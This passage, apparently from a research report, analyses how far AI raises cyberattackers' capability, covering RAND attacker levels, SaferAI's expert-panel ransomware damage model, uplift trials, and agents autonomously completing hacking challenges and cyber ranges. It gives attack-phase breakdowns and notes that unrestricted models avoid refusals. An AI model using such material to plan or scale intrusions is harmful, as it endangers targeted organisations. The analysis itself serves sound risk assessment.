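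In March 2025 the researchers applied the method to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 50 new challenges and allowing 30 commands per attempt. The model solved 12 challenges, including both of the trivial ones, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. However, the paper's list of successes includes one challenge labelled hard, with a success rate of 10%. The model often mistyped commands or fell back on generic strategies. The researchers concluded that it could neither carry out a whole attack nor help much with a serious one, and that AI at that time gave attackers speed and scale rather than new abilities. That conclusion is now out of date, since later models have completed whole cyber ranges.

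The breakdown by skill has aged better, but it needs careful interpretation. The model solved 40% of challenges in operational security, which includes avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. Based on these results and their analysis of attacks, the researchers argued that testers were neglecting AI's potential to help attackers hide. They also acknowledged that the hiding tasks needed shorter sequences of correct commands, so those tasks may have been easier. The model also did much better when it could see how the detection worked, which real attackers usually can't. It searched a large file system without triggering one type of detector in 50% of attempts with that information and in 5% without it.

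The paper mainly offers a method for measuring costs. Its results are success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, which the researchers did not convert into hours or dollars. To connect the method to RAND's budgets, someone would first have to estimate what each phase would cost a human attacker.

Some benchmarks put a dollar value on the result of a task instead of the work it takes. BountyBench, from 2025, uses real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), so a model's score can be stated as the value of the bounties it would have earned. This is useful for judging whether an attack is profitable. A gang that spends $12,000 on each break-in needs victims worth more than that to it, but at $168 per break-in it could profit from a target as small as a dental practice.

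A bounty is a poor measure of an attacker's level because the company sets it according to its own needs and means. Two equally difficult vulnerabilities could have very different bounties, and a $10,000 bounty does not mean that finding the flaw takes an OC2 budget. IAPS notes that many open-source projects offer little or nothing for serious flaws, and that researchers have a stronger financial incentive to sell to brokers, criminals and governments.

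### What one more attack costs a state

The RAND (2024) report that set out the five levels warned about pricing attacks. Its example is an estimate that "it costs $500,000 to buy or develop" a vulnerability that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. An ordinary criminal who wants to use such a vulnerability once has to spend the full $500,000. A state agency may already have one that it can reuse. For the agency, the relevant figure is the marginal cost of one more operation, which is far lower than the full cost of building the capability.

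If *F* is the cost of developing a capability, *m* the marginal cost of using it and *n* the number of operations, the average cost per operation is:

F / n + m

A $500,000 vulnerability used in 50 operations costs $10,000 per operation, plus running costs. Once the agency has bought it, only the running costs, *m*, affect the decision to attack. Reuse is limited because each operation gives defenders another chance to discover the vulnerability. But states have other ways to keep costs down. IAPS describes how China channels newly discovered vulnerabilities to the state, which can keep them for its own operations.

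RAND's budget for an OC4 operation, up to $10 million, makes sense only for an organisation that already exists, because a newcomer could not do as much with the same sum. For comparison, the US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, with another $2.6 billion for training.

AI models now offer a similar advantage to people with very little money. The $168 for a Zero Energy run is a marginal cost too. The full cost includes training the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both much older models than Astra. The developer has already paid for training, and the customer pays only for the tokens. States can also benefit. IAPS expects that those with enough computing power could train specialised systems to find vulnerabilities in a target's software on demand, instead of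 relying on a stockpile.

A budget ceiling can therefore lead a defender to underestimate or overestimate attackers. An amateur with $1,000 and an unrestricted copy of Astra can afford five attacks like the one on Zero Energy, so a defender who assumes that this budget only allows amateurish attacks will underestimate him. But the $168 price excludes servers, supervision and access to an unrestricted model, so it doesn't show that every amateur can now attack like a professional. A security measure that costs $500,000 to defeat may also give false comfort, because the agency the defender fears may have already paid that amount.

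## Can expert panels turn benchmark scores into estimates for each attacker level?

A budget shows which attackers could afford an attack, but not how many of them would try it or how often they would succeed against a real company. No hacking test measures either number, and criminals publish very little about their failures, so some researchers ask specialists to estimate both. An expert panel gives this process a structure, often with several rounds in which members see and discuss one another's estimates (the Delphi method).

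SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has tried this with RAND's levels. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack. For each one they estimated the damage it causes in a year without AI, and then the damage it would cause if the attackers had AI of a given ability. The calculation has four factors:

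annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

An increase in either of the first two factors corresponds to the volume claim, and an increase in the probability of success corresponds roughly to the uplift claim. The attacker's level is an input to this calculation, so the researchers estimate how much more damage an OC3 gang, for example, does with AI, without asking whether the gang now belongs at OC4.

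### Nine attacks and their levels

The table lists the nine scenarios. The last column gives the estimated change in annual damage when attackers use the best AI available in October 2025.

| Level | Attack | Target | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing, then altering a genuine invoice | Small and medium-sized firms, regional banks | Up, by more than in any other scenario |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion using bought passwords | Data-rich organisations such as clinics and law firms | Up |
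| OC2 | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them | Small and medium-sized firms | Up |
| OC3 | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms | Up |
| OC3 | Ransomware | Large firms | Down |
| OC4 | Sabotage of an electricity network | Regional utility | Up |
| OC4 | Sabotage of an electricity network | Major utility in several states | Up |
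| OC5 | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself | Large weapons manufacturer | Down |

Damage rises in seven of the nine scenarios, but that count is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general because the researchers had left out scenarios where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. They also assumed that attackers could use a model's full abilities without safeguards, and that defenders would not improve.

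### One ransomware scenario without AI

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, OC3 ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. A language model produced the estimates for the other eight. In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into a company of 75 to 250 employees through a vulnerable web application. It copies the company's files, encrypts the originals, and demands money both to unlock them and to keep the copies private. The gang is an "affiliate", meaning it uses a larger criminal group's ransomware and gives that group a share of the ransom.

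Murray and colleagues estimated the number of such gangs through a chain of assumptions. They started with about 700 affiliates and assumed that 200 of them were OC3 gangs. They then assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of the right size, that 40% of those both copy and encrypt files, and that 29% of those get in through a software vulnerability. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of 1 to 40. They had three rough figures for how many attempts a gang makes each year: 150 based on its working time, 350 based on records of past attacks, and 400 based on how often it would need a payout to stay motivated. They settled on 200.

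They then divided the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, which has 14 tactics, or types of goal that an attacker pursues. They included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the whole attack and another step did not already cover it. Scouting and preparation count as certain to succeed. The other nine steps are getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, exploring the network, moving to other machines, collecting data, keeping remote control, sending the data out, and encrypting it:

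0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 6.4%

Each number is the chance that an attacker who reaches a step will complete it, so the numbers can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent.

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, made up of $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 in expected ransom, since about 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. Ten gangs making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% success rate, would therefore cause about $104 million of damage a year. (The paper rounds the damage per attack and gets $102 million.)

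### From a benchmark score to a change in risk

The researchers then had to decide what a benchmark score implies for each of these numbers. They assigned each factor to either Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles on which Dean based his forecast, or BountyBench, the set of real vulnerabilities with bounties. They used BountyBench for getting in, running code, gaining privileges, and the number of gangs and attempts. They used Cybench for moving between machines, encryption, ransom negotiation, and the cost of the damage.

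Experts cannot easily picture what "55% on Cybench" means for a ransomware gang, so the researchers converted each score into the hardest task that a model could solve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved about 20 Cybench tasks. The researchers ranked the tasks from shortest to longest by the fastest human team's time, and the 20th took 45 minutes. They had no simulated estimates for that task, so they used the next hardest task that had them, which took 43 minutes. They assumed that a model with this score could solve that task and everything easier.

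The conversion for BountyBench is odder. The best result the researchers knew of was five solved tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the model as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. By the same rule, a model that solved only the hardest task would count as able to solve only the nine easiest. The rule produces a neat scale but discards most of the information about what the model can do.

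The table shows the simulated experts' most likely values for AI as of October 2025 and for AI that can solve the hardest task in each set they were asked about. The bottom row multiplies these values in the same way as the baseline, using the original values for steps that nobody re-estimated.

| Factor | No AI | October 2025 AI | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
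| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Getting in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | $947,000 |
| Annual damage | $104 million | About $250 million | About $550 million |

With October 2025 AI, no row above the total rises by more than about a fifth, but the total more than doubles because the increases multiply. The higher success rate accounts for more than half of the total's increase on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions of multiplied factors add up. None of the individual estimates looks alarming, and an expert asked only about the total might well have guessed a smaller change.

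The paper's own totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, so they reflect the experts' uncertainty. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. The simulation fits a probability distribution to each answer, picks an expert at random, draws one value for each factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times.

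In the simulation, the most likely damage with October 2025 AI is $103 million, and the middle 90% of results run from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. With AI that saturates both benchmarks, the most likely damage is $196 million, and the middle 90% run from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The baseline of $102 million is a simple product of best guesses, whereas the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and lies well below its average. The similarity of these two figures therefore doesn't mean that AI changes nothing.

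The width of these ranges matters more than the choice of central figure. At October 2025 capabilities, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and see them as a starting point for criticism.

### How the results differ by level

The researchers found no consistent relationship between an attacker's level and how much AI helps. October 2025 AI helped OC1 phishing most, which is consistent with language models already writing persuasive emails and being able to gather information about recipients. But the gains in the other scenarios didn't follow the order of attacker levels. The number of attacks rose most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft. The number of attempts per attacker wasn't the main source of change in any scenario.

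The two decreases are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts' explanations suggested that the AI of the time would get in the way of an OC5 agency more than it would help. That is conceivable, but an agency with OC5 resources could simply stop using a tool that got in its way. The researchers also noticed that the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a distribution with this mean, where *a* and *b* are the limits and *m* is the most likely value:

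mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the limits are 1 and 40 and the most likely value is 10, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the limits to 8 and 12, the mean falls to 10. The estimated number of attackers drops by 26%, although nobody has argued that there would be fewer.

The researchers included two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended targets. For OC3 ransomware, they found no clear sign of this, since the number of gangs attacking small firms grew while the number attacking large firms hardly changed. The OC4 results were mixed. The number of attackers targeting large utilities grew relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large utilities increased less. The researchers estimate that the large utility's defences are between the upper end of SL3 and the lower end of SL4, and that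 the small utility's are at SL3 or just below.

These pairs are the closest the study comes to measuring a change of level. A more direct test would keep the attack and the target fixed and vary only the attacker. If the panel thought an OC2 attacker with AI would break into a particular company as often as an OC3 gang without AI, that would be evidence of a move from OC2 to OC3, at least for that attack. The nine scenarios can't show this because the OC2 attackers steal or sell data while the OC3 gangs deploy ransomware or disrupt services, so a difference between the levels could reflect the attackers, the attacks or the targets.

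### Where people and simulated experts disagree

The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine joined the human panel. Each member gave 50 sets of numbers, one for each of ten factors at five levels of AI ability, then discussed them in an online workshop and revised them. SaferAI says this took eight weeks and cost about $10,000 for one scenario.

For the simulated panel, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary experts and asked for estimates from each. The simulated probability estimates differed from the human ones by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These differences also multiply, so the human panel's estimate of the increase in total damage was sometimes more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's.

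Some of the simulated panel's greater caution may come from its instructions. One simulated expert is told to give "conservative estimates on attacker capabilities", and another is described as "risk-averse". All five are defenders, analysts or researchers, and none breaks into systems for a living. The comparison is also uneven because the two panels' estimates for October 2025 AI refer to different benchmark tasks. On Cybench, the human panel's estimates assume a model that can solve only an 11-minute task, while the simulated panel's assume one that can solve a 43-minute task. On BountyBench, the human panel's task is slightly harder than the simulated panel's according to the paper's list of tasks, but the paper's text ranks it lower.

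The human average also has a weakness, because a minority of very high results pulls it above the range that contains the middle half. Suppose eight experts expect damage to double and one expects it to rise a hundredfold. The average is then about a 13-fold increase, which none of them expects. A defender would learn more from seeing the individual estimates and the reasons for them.

The panel's reasons are informative. Some members thought AI would create few new ransomware gangs because the main obstacle isn't technical. LockBit, once the leading ransomware group, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and better hacking skills don't provide that money or a criminal reputation. Others replied that newcomers could work alone using old, public ransomware code. Members also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some stressed that AI could speed up the slowest technical work,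 while others doubted that a gang would want to attract more police attention. Defenders and researchers can investigate each disagreement separately.

The panel also made some mistakes. One expert gave a value three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Members whose estimates were far from the group's didn't always express more uncertainty. The correlation between distance from the group's estimate and expressed uncertainty ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, which suggests that some members were much better than others at recognising when they might be wrong.

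### What the panel adds to intuition

SaferAI's researchers say that relying on only two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. Some experts told them that a task wasn't relevant to the step they had to estimate. The worst mismatch is ransom negotiation. The study linked this step to Cybench partly because the benchmark's cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang can encrypt files, but the experts could hardly infer from those puzzles whether a victim would pay. SaferAI plans to add cyber ranges, analysis of transcripts from AI runs, incident records and other public evidence.

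A simpler approach would be to show experts everything known about an AI model and ask how much damage it will cause. They could then account for effects that the four-factor calculation leaves out. If an attack becomes very profitable, more gangs will try it, and if losses become large enough, companies will improve their defences. SaferAI's model treats its factors as independent, so a higher success rate doesn't raise the number of gangs unless the experts allowed for this when they estimated that number.

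SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question leads each of them to imagine a different attack. This is a good reason to break the problem down, but easier agreement isn't evidence that the estimates are accurate. Nine experts may agree on every step and still reject the overall estimate, in which case the problem is how the model combines the steps. The sensible solution is to ask both kinds of question and investigate any large gap between the answers, which SaferAI hopes to do.

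For now, the panel mostly provides a record of assumptions that others can check. A security team that knows its backups are isolated from the network can lower the 80% figure for encryption and see how much the total changes. It cannot do that with a statement that AI "significantly" helps ransomware gangs.

### Other ways to combine the evidence

UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity proposed using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities with a rule for how each quantity depends on the others. New evidence about one quantity changes the probabilities of the quantities connected to it.

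Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can raise amateurs from OC1 to OC2. The model then passes a test that it would pass 80% of the time if it had this ability and 30% of the time if it did not. The updated probability is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40%

If a trial with people then produces a result that is 3.5 times as likely if the model has the ability, the probability rises to 70%. This method estimates the probability that a model supports a particular level, which SaferAI's damage estimates do not give. But the second step is valid only if the trial provides independent information. Two sets of similar hacking puzzles would not be independent, and an analyst who treated them as if they were would become too confident. An expert panel usually has to supply the 80% and the 30%.

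SaferAI's model is also a Bayesian network, but it runs in one direction, from benchmark scores to damage. Murray and colleagues note that it doesn't support some queries, such as how likely one attack step is to succeed given that another has succeeded. It also doesn't update the experts' estimates when new attacks become known.

A less precise option is to use broad bands. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal by Wisakanto and colleagues that places likelihood and severity in bands, each covering at least an order of magnitude. The ransomware estimate has a 200-fold range, so bands of this size may present it more honestly. However, they would also hide a doubling of damage, which a defender would want to know about.

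### Checking the panel against reality

SaferAI has not yet tested its models against data on real incidents. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest a basic check, in which a model is reviewed if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage but annual figures show no effect. This check would be hard to apply to a single scenario. The ten gangs in the ransomware example would collect about $21 million a year in ransoms, out of the $813 million that the analysis company Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. That total was down by more than a third from the year before. If the ten gangs doubled their income, the total would rise by less than 3%, which is too small to notice among changes of that size.

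The individual estimates are easier to test, and even the baseline needs testing. The historical figure of 350 attempts a year rests partly on records showing that LockBit had about three victims per affiliate per year. The researchers treated each affiliate here as one person and multiplied by ten to get a gang's total, but elsewhere they count a whole gang as one affiliate. If three victims is the total for a whole gang, and one attempt in ten succeeds, the gang made about 30 attempts a year. The final estimate of 200 gives more weight to the gang's working time, but it still implies about 13 successful attacks per gang each year. Since many affiliates are one or two people, the right figure may lie somewhere in between.

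Organisers can also test a panel's judgement on questions that will soon have answers. For example, members could predict the success rate of each group in a trial of people with and without AI, before the results are reported, or how often a new model will finish a particular cyber range. If an expert gives 90% ranges for 20 such questions, about 18 should contain the right answer. An expert who gets only 12 is overconfident, and the organisers could widen her ranges or give her answers less weight. This would be better than giving all nine experts equal weight, as SaferAI does. However, a good score would not prove that an expert can predict the behaviour of an OC5 agency, which no trial can recreate.

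### When models outgrow the benchmarks

The mapping stops working once models can solve the hardest tasks, because SaferAI's network then produces the same estimate for every better model. For example, if GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both solved everything in Cybench and BountyBench, they would receive identical damage estimates, even though AISI found that Astra could take over the hardened Zero Energy network and Sol could not.

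The "current" estimates were already out of date when the paper appeared in December 2025. The Cybench estimates relied on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although Peters had cited a score of about 80% for Claude Opus 4.5 the month before. The BountyBench estimates relied on o3, a model from April, because the benchmark's public leaderboard had no results for newer models. The saturated column in the table above is therefore probably a better guide to models from 2026, but it gives only a minimum, and the experts who estimated it had never seen such models.

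Harder tests would extend the scale, but each would need a new set of expert estimates. At $10,000 per scenario, a human panel for all nine would cost about $90,000, which is little for a government or a leading AI developer. The eight weeks a panel takes are a bigger problem, because AISI's estimate that hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months implies growth of about 30% in that time. A panel that starts work when a model is released may finish after attackers have a better one.

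## Do people with AI help perform like more capable attackers?

SaferAI's experts had to imagine how much further an attacker would get with AI. Researchers can measure this for some attackers in an uplift trial. RAND's trial and its follow-up with an AI agent, published four weeks apart, led to very different conclusions.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

Participants worked on three attack chains, each a complete attack divided into questions. The chains covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND grouped the participants by skill, from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. Half of the participants had access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

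Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, the share of people who finished was higher with AI, by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND says its estimates of how much AI helped people complete whole chains were generally not statistically significant.

An insignificant result doesn't mean that there was no uplift. If half of the participants were novices, there were about 39 novices with AI and 39 without. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size can be as wide as 22 points, so an observed gain of 18 points would be compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of 40. The number of people needed in each group, *n*, depends on the completion rate, *p*, and the size of the gain, *d*:

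n ≈ 15.7 × p × (1 − p) / d²

This formula gives the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of a given size at the usual 5% significance level. With completion rates near 50%, a trial would need about 121 people per group to detect an 18-point gain and about 1,570 to detect a 5-point gain. A trial of 157 people could have detected a very large effect but could easily have missed a moderate one.

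AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. RAND distinguishes this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, from a boost across all tasks. This kind of help might lead more beginners to attempt attacks without enabling many to finish them.

Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were also not statistically significant. They are hard to interpret because they exclude people who didn't finish. If AI helped some slower novices finish, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed.

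Refusals also reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. The trial measured the help people got from commercial chatbots with their standard safeguards. An attacker using an open-weight model without safeguards would avoid most of this delay.

### Other evidence on beginners

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues) found a small but statistically significant gain from AI help on easier tasks. "Script kiddies" are low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's code. The researchers designed eight tasks realistic for such attackers, divided each into steps, and had 38 novices make 101 attempts. Some attempts used code written by AI models from mid-2025, and others used only the internet. Novices with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval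 0.16 to 1.71).

The statistical evidence for this result is fairly weak. The group with AI-written code did better on seven of the eight tasks, but if the code made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about 7% of the time. A second analysis, which compared the effects task by task, estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would do better than a random participant without it. The confidence interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value expected if the code had no effect.

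Che and colleagues also found that weaker participants benefited most. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed, on average, 47% of the gap to the top performers. If the researchers ranked people by their unassisted results, part of this improvement may be due to chance, since people who do unusually badly on a first attempt tend to do better on the next even without help.

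Trials can get more information from a small number of people by having each person work both with and without AI. *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) did this for reverse engineering. Its 24 experts and 24 novices each solved one challenge with an AI assistant and one without, so differences in skill between people could not be mistaken for an effect of AI. This design needs two equally hard challenges, so the researchers balanced theirs for size, complexity and difficulty. Few trials could use it for a whole attack, because people would learn too much from the first attack before trying the second.

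### The same challenges with an agent

In the follow-up, Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. Their prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and they intervened only to get around processes that had stopped responding.

| | Trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | 157 people, half of them with AI | An AI agent with minimal human oversight |
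| AI models | Chatbots from 2025 | Claude Code with Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Time | Up to eight hours | Under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | Almost nobody finished | The agent solved all of them |

Sperisen and colleagues concluded that hacking abilities that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025 are now available to anyone who can install Claude Code. They also thought it reasonable to assume that novices can already exploit many unpatched systems or will be able to very soon.

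The evidence for the first conclusion is strong for the agent but indirect for novices. The researchers ran the agent themselves, so they did not test whether a novice would have installed it correctly, given it a usable instruction and recognised when it was stuck. These steps are much easier than learning to write an exploit, and a chatbot can help with the installation, but a second trial in which novices used the agent would show how many still fail.

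The time and cost figures are also slightly lower than they would be for an attack on a fresh system, because in at least one case a model used progress that a different model had already made on the target. The total was less than $20, so the agent would still be cheap if the true cost were several times higher. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could likewise benefit from an earlier break-in that a victim had not fully cleaned up.

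### Why the agent did so much better

Three things changed between RAND's two studies. The models were newer, they carried out the attack instead of advising a participant, and the result no longer depended on how well the participant used the advice. The studies can't separate the effects of these changes, but other experiments give some idea of how important they were.

Newer models may give better advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans studied transcripts from a 2025 biology trial and found that the models had often given novices incorrect advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. If chatbots made similar mistakes in RAND's hacking trial, some participants may have followed instructions that could not have worked.

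But a university hacking competition suggests that results depend on whether the same models assist people or work autonomously. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis et al., 2026) studied 41 participants who had 24 hours to work on 17 new challenges with an AI assistant. The researchers also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents, using the same three Claude models as the assistant. The best agent, running Sonnet 4.5, scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time for about $95, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Claude Code with the same model would have come third.

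One of the three models, Opus 4.1, was also available in RAND's trial. Running in the best agent, it scored 4,300 points and would have placed fifth. It could therefore beat most human teams at a university competition while working alone, so the age of the models is unlikely to explain the whole difference between RAND's studies. The comparison is not exact, because the challenges were different and the agents could make up to three attempts at each one.

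Model quality still mattered a great deal. Averaged over the four agents, Sonnet 4.5 solved 49% of challenges, Opus 4.1 solved 35% and the older Haiku 3.5 solved 15%. The best agent's score fell from 4,900 points to 1,100 when it used Haiku.

The chat records show how people hindered the AI. Before the competition, 80% of participants said they would work with the AI by trial and error, but participants most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked the AI to solve it. They rejected fewer than 1% of the commands it suggested and typically returned a command's output within 23 seconds. An expert who reviewed some of the records concluded that people were relaying commands and output between the AI and the computer without assessing the steps themselves. An agent can run commands without a person to relay them.

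Some participants did contribute to the AI's success. Those with more experience using AI on security problems succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for those with less. The expert reviewer thought people who knew about hacking helped by suggesting hypotheses and supplying details the model could not observe, such as a deliberate delay in a server's reply. One participant with no hacking experience solved several challenges by asking the assistant to explain things and using the answers to give it better tasks. The least successful participants often kept resubmitting the same challenge, hoping for a better answer, which worked only 13% of the time.

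These differences are only suggestive, because Tang and colleagues did not assign people to levels of experience, and some of the groups were very small. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

### Do beginners or experts gain more?

The evidence on who gains most from AI is contradictory. Novices gained more than technical participants in RAND's trial, and weaker novices gained more than stronger ones in the script-kiddie study. But in a much larger competition, the best teams gained the most.

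NeuroGrid was a 72-hour competition with 36 challenges, run by the security training company Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* gives results for 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. According to Hack The Box, 73.3% of the AI teams completed challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams. Channel Insider's *Hack the Box* reports that some weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than those without because they got stuck in unproductive loops.

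Teams chose for themselves whether to enter with AI, so these differences don't measure uplift. A team that builds and enters its own hacking agent probably has more technical skill than the average team that doesn't. Hack The Box also sells security training, so it has an interest in concluding that AI works best for skilled people.

The results may still be compatible with RAND's. On an easy task, many skilled people will succeed without AI, so only beginners have much room to improve. On a hard task, beginners may fail even with AI, while experts know enough to direct it and notice its mistakes. AI could therefore appear to help beginners most in one study and experts most in another because the tasks differed in difficulty. As agents need less direction, they should be able to help beginners on more tasks.

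### What the results imply for OC1 and OC2

A complete novice starts below OC1, but some of the technical participants were probably at about that level. The trial gave them only eight hours, while an OC1 operation can last several days.

Even a statistically certain gain of 18 points would not have shown that AI raised novices to OC1. Suppose 10% of novices finished a chain without AI and 28% finished with it, while 50% of technical people finished without AI. The novices' completion rate would have nearly tripled but still be far below that of the technical people. To show that AI raises novices to the next level, a trial has to compare novices who have AI with people from that level who don't.

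Some evidence suggests that novices with 2025 chatbots could get further with simple attacks, but there is no good evidence that they could perform like OC1 attackers. The 2026 agent changes this estimate considerably, because it solved challenges that technical people with chatbots had failed to solve in a working day, and it cost a small fraction of OC1's $1,000 ceiling. Someone below OC1 who can run such an agent can probably match or exceed an OC1 attacker on attacks like these.

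The case for OC2 is weaker because there is no comparison with professionals. The harder challenges might take a competent professional an afternoon or a month, and we can't tell which from the fact that less skilled people failed them. In addition, Opus 4.6 did not finish The Last Ones in AISI's tests, even though that attack is much shorter than an OC2 operation.

Other agents have come closer to professional performance. HackerOne, a security company, describes a Stanford test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, where an agent called ARTEMIS placed second overall and outperformed nine of ten human testers. This is better evidence of OC2 skill than a puzzle score because the human testers were professionals. But the test did not measure how much the agent would help a less skilled person.

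To assign a capability level to a person using AI, an analyst therefore needs to know whether the person must steer the model. If the model needs no steering, its score when working alone is a reasonable guide to what a novice can do with it. If it does need steering, it may support an OC2 operation when an expert uses it but help a novice very little. A tester could check this by giving the same tasks to the model alone, to novices with the model and to experts with the model. Similar results would suggest that the operator's skill no longer matters much, while a large advantage for experts would mean that it does.

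The answer may differ between tests and real targets. In May 2026, testers who had used Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable hacking models in real environments said the models may still need significant human expertise, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). By December, two OpenAI models had taken over the hardened Zero Energy network on their own, Help Net Security reported. But AISI had chosen their target and goal, which a novice would have to do without help.

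### Why these studies stop below OC3

Neither of RAND's studies resembles an OC3 operation. Most participants were much less skilled than an OC3 team, they had one day, and no one actively defended the systems they attacked. Sperisen and colleagues recommend adding active defenders to future tests, but acknowledge that this costs much more and makes the results depend on the defenders' skill.

A trial at OC3 would also be expensive. Twenty teams of ten with AI and twenty without, each working for three months, would use 180,000 hours of professional time, or $18 million at $100 an hour. By the formula above, a trial of that size could reliably detect only gains of about 44 percentage points or more. The AI model would also be at least three months old by the end. For OC4 and OC5, researchers would have to recruit intelligence agencies.

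For attackers who are already this capable, completing a set challenge may also be the wrong thing to measure. If NeuroGrid's elite teams really did complete four times as many tasks because of AI, the benefit was mainly that they got more done. A criminal group with the same advantage might attack four times as many companies, but a trial that recorded only whether it could break into one company would show no uplift.

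## Why can a high test score misstate operational capability?

A test is valid for a purpose if its scores are good evidence of what that purpose requires, so the same test can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. There is no reason to doubt that the 73% AISI recorded for Mythos Preview accurately measured how well the model solves expert-level puzzles. But the model finished the 32-step test The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, completing 22 steps on average. The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps completed, so the seven failures averaged about 18. A planner who expected about three in four expert-level attacks to succeed because of the 73% score would have been badly wrong.

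Finishing a range is better evidence, but it covers only one simulated network under one set of rules. AISI calls evaluations "an imperfect measure of AI's real-world impact". A score can mislead if the test leaves out whole kinds of attack or makes the attacks it includes easier or harder than they would be in reality.

### Which kinds of attack the tests include

RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, is a useful checklist. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real-world success, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases. The last column below is inferred from the published designs of AISI's and the developers' tests.

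| Category | Attack vectors | Regularly tested |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Flaws with an available patch; flaws reported but not fully patched; individual zero-days; access to zero-days at scale | 3 of 4 (not access at scale) |
| Compromising existing credentials | Social engineering; guessing or cracking passwords; finding exposed credentials; expanding illegitimate access | 3 of 4 (social engineering only rarely) |
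| Undermining the access control system | Flaws in encryption or authentication; deliberate backdoors; flaws in the system's code; secret material that undermines a protocol | 2 of 4 (the two kinds of flaw) |
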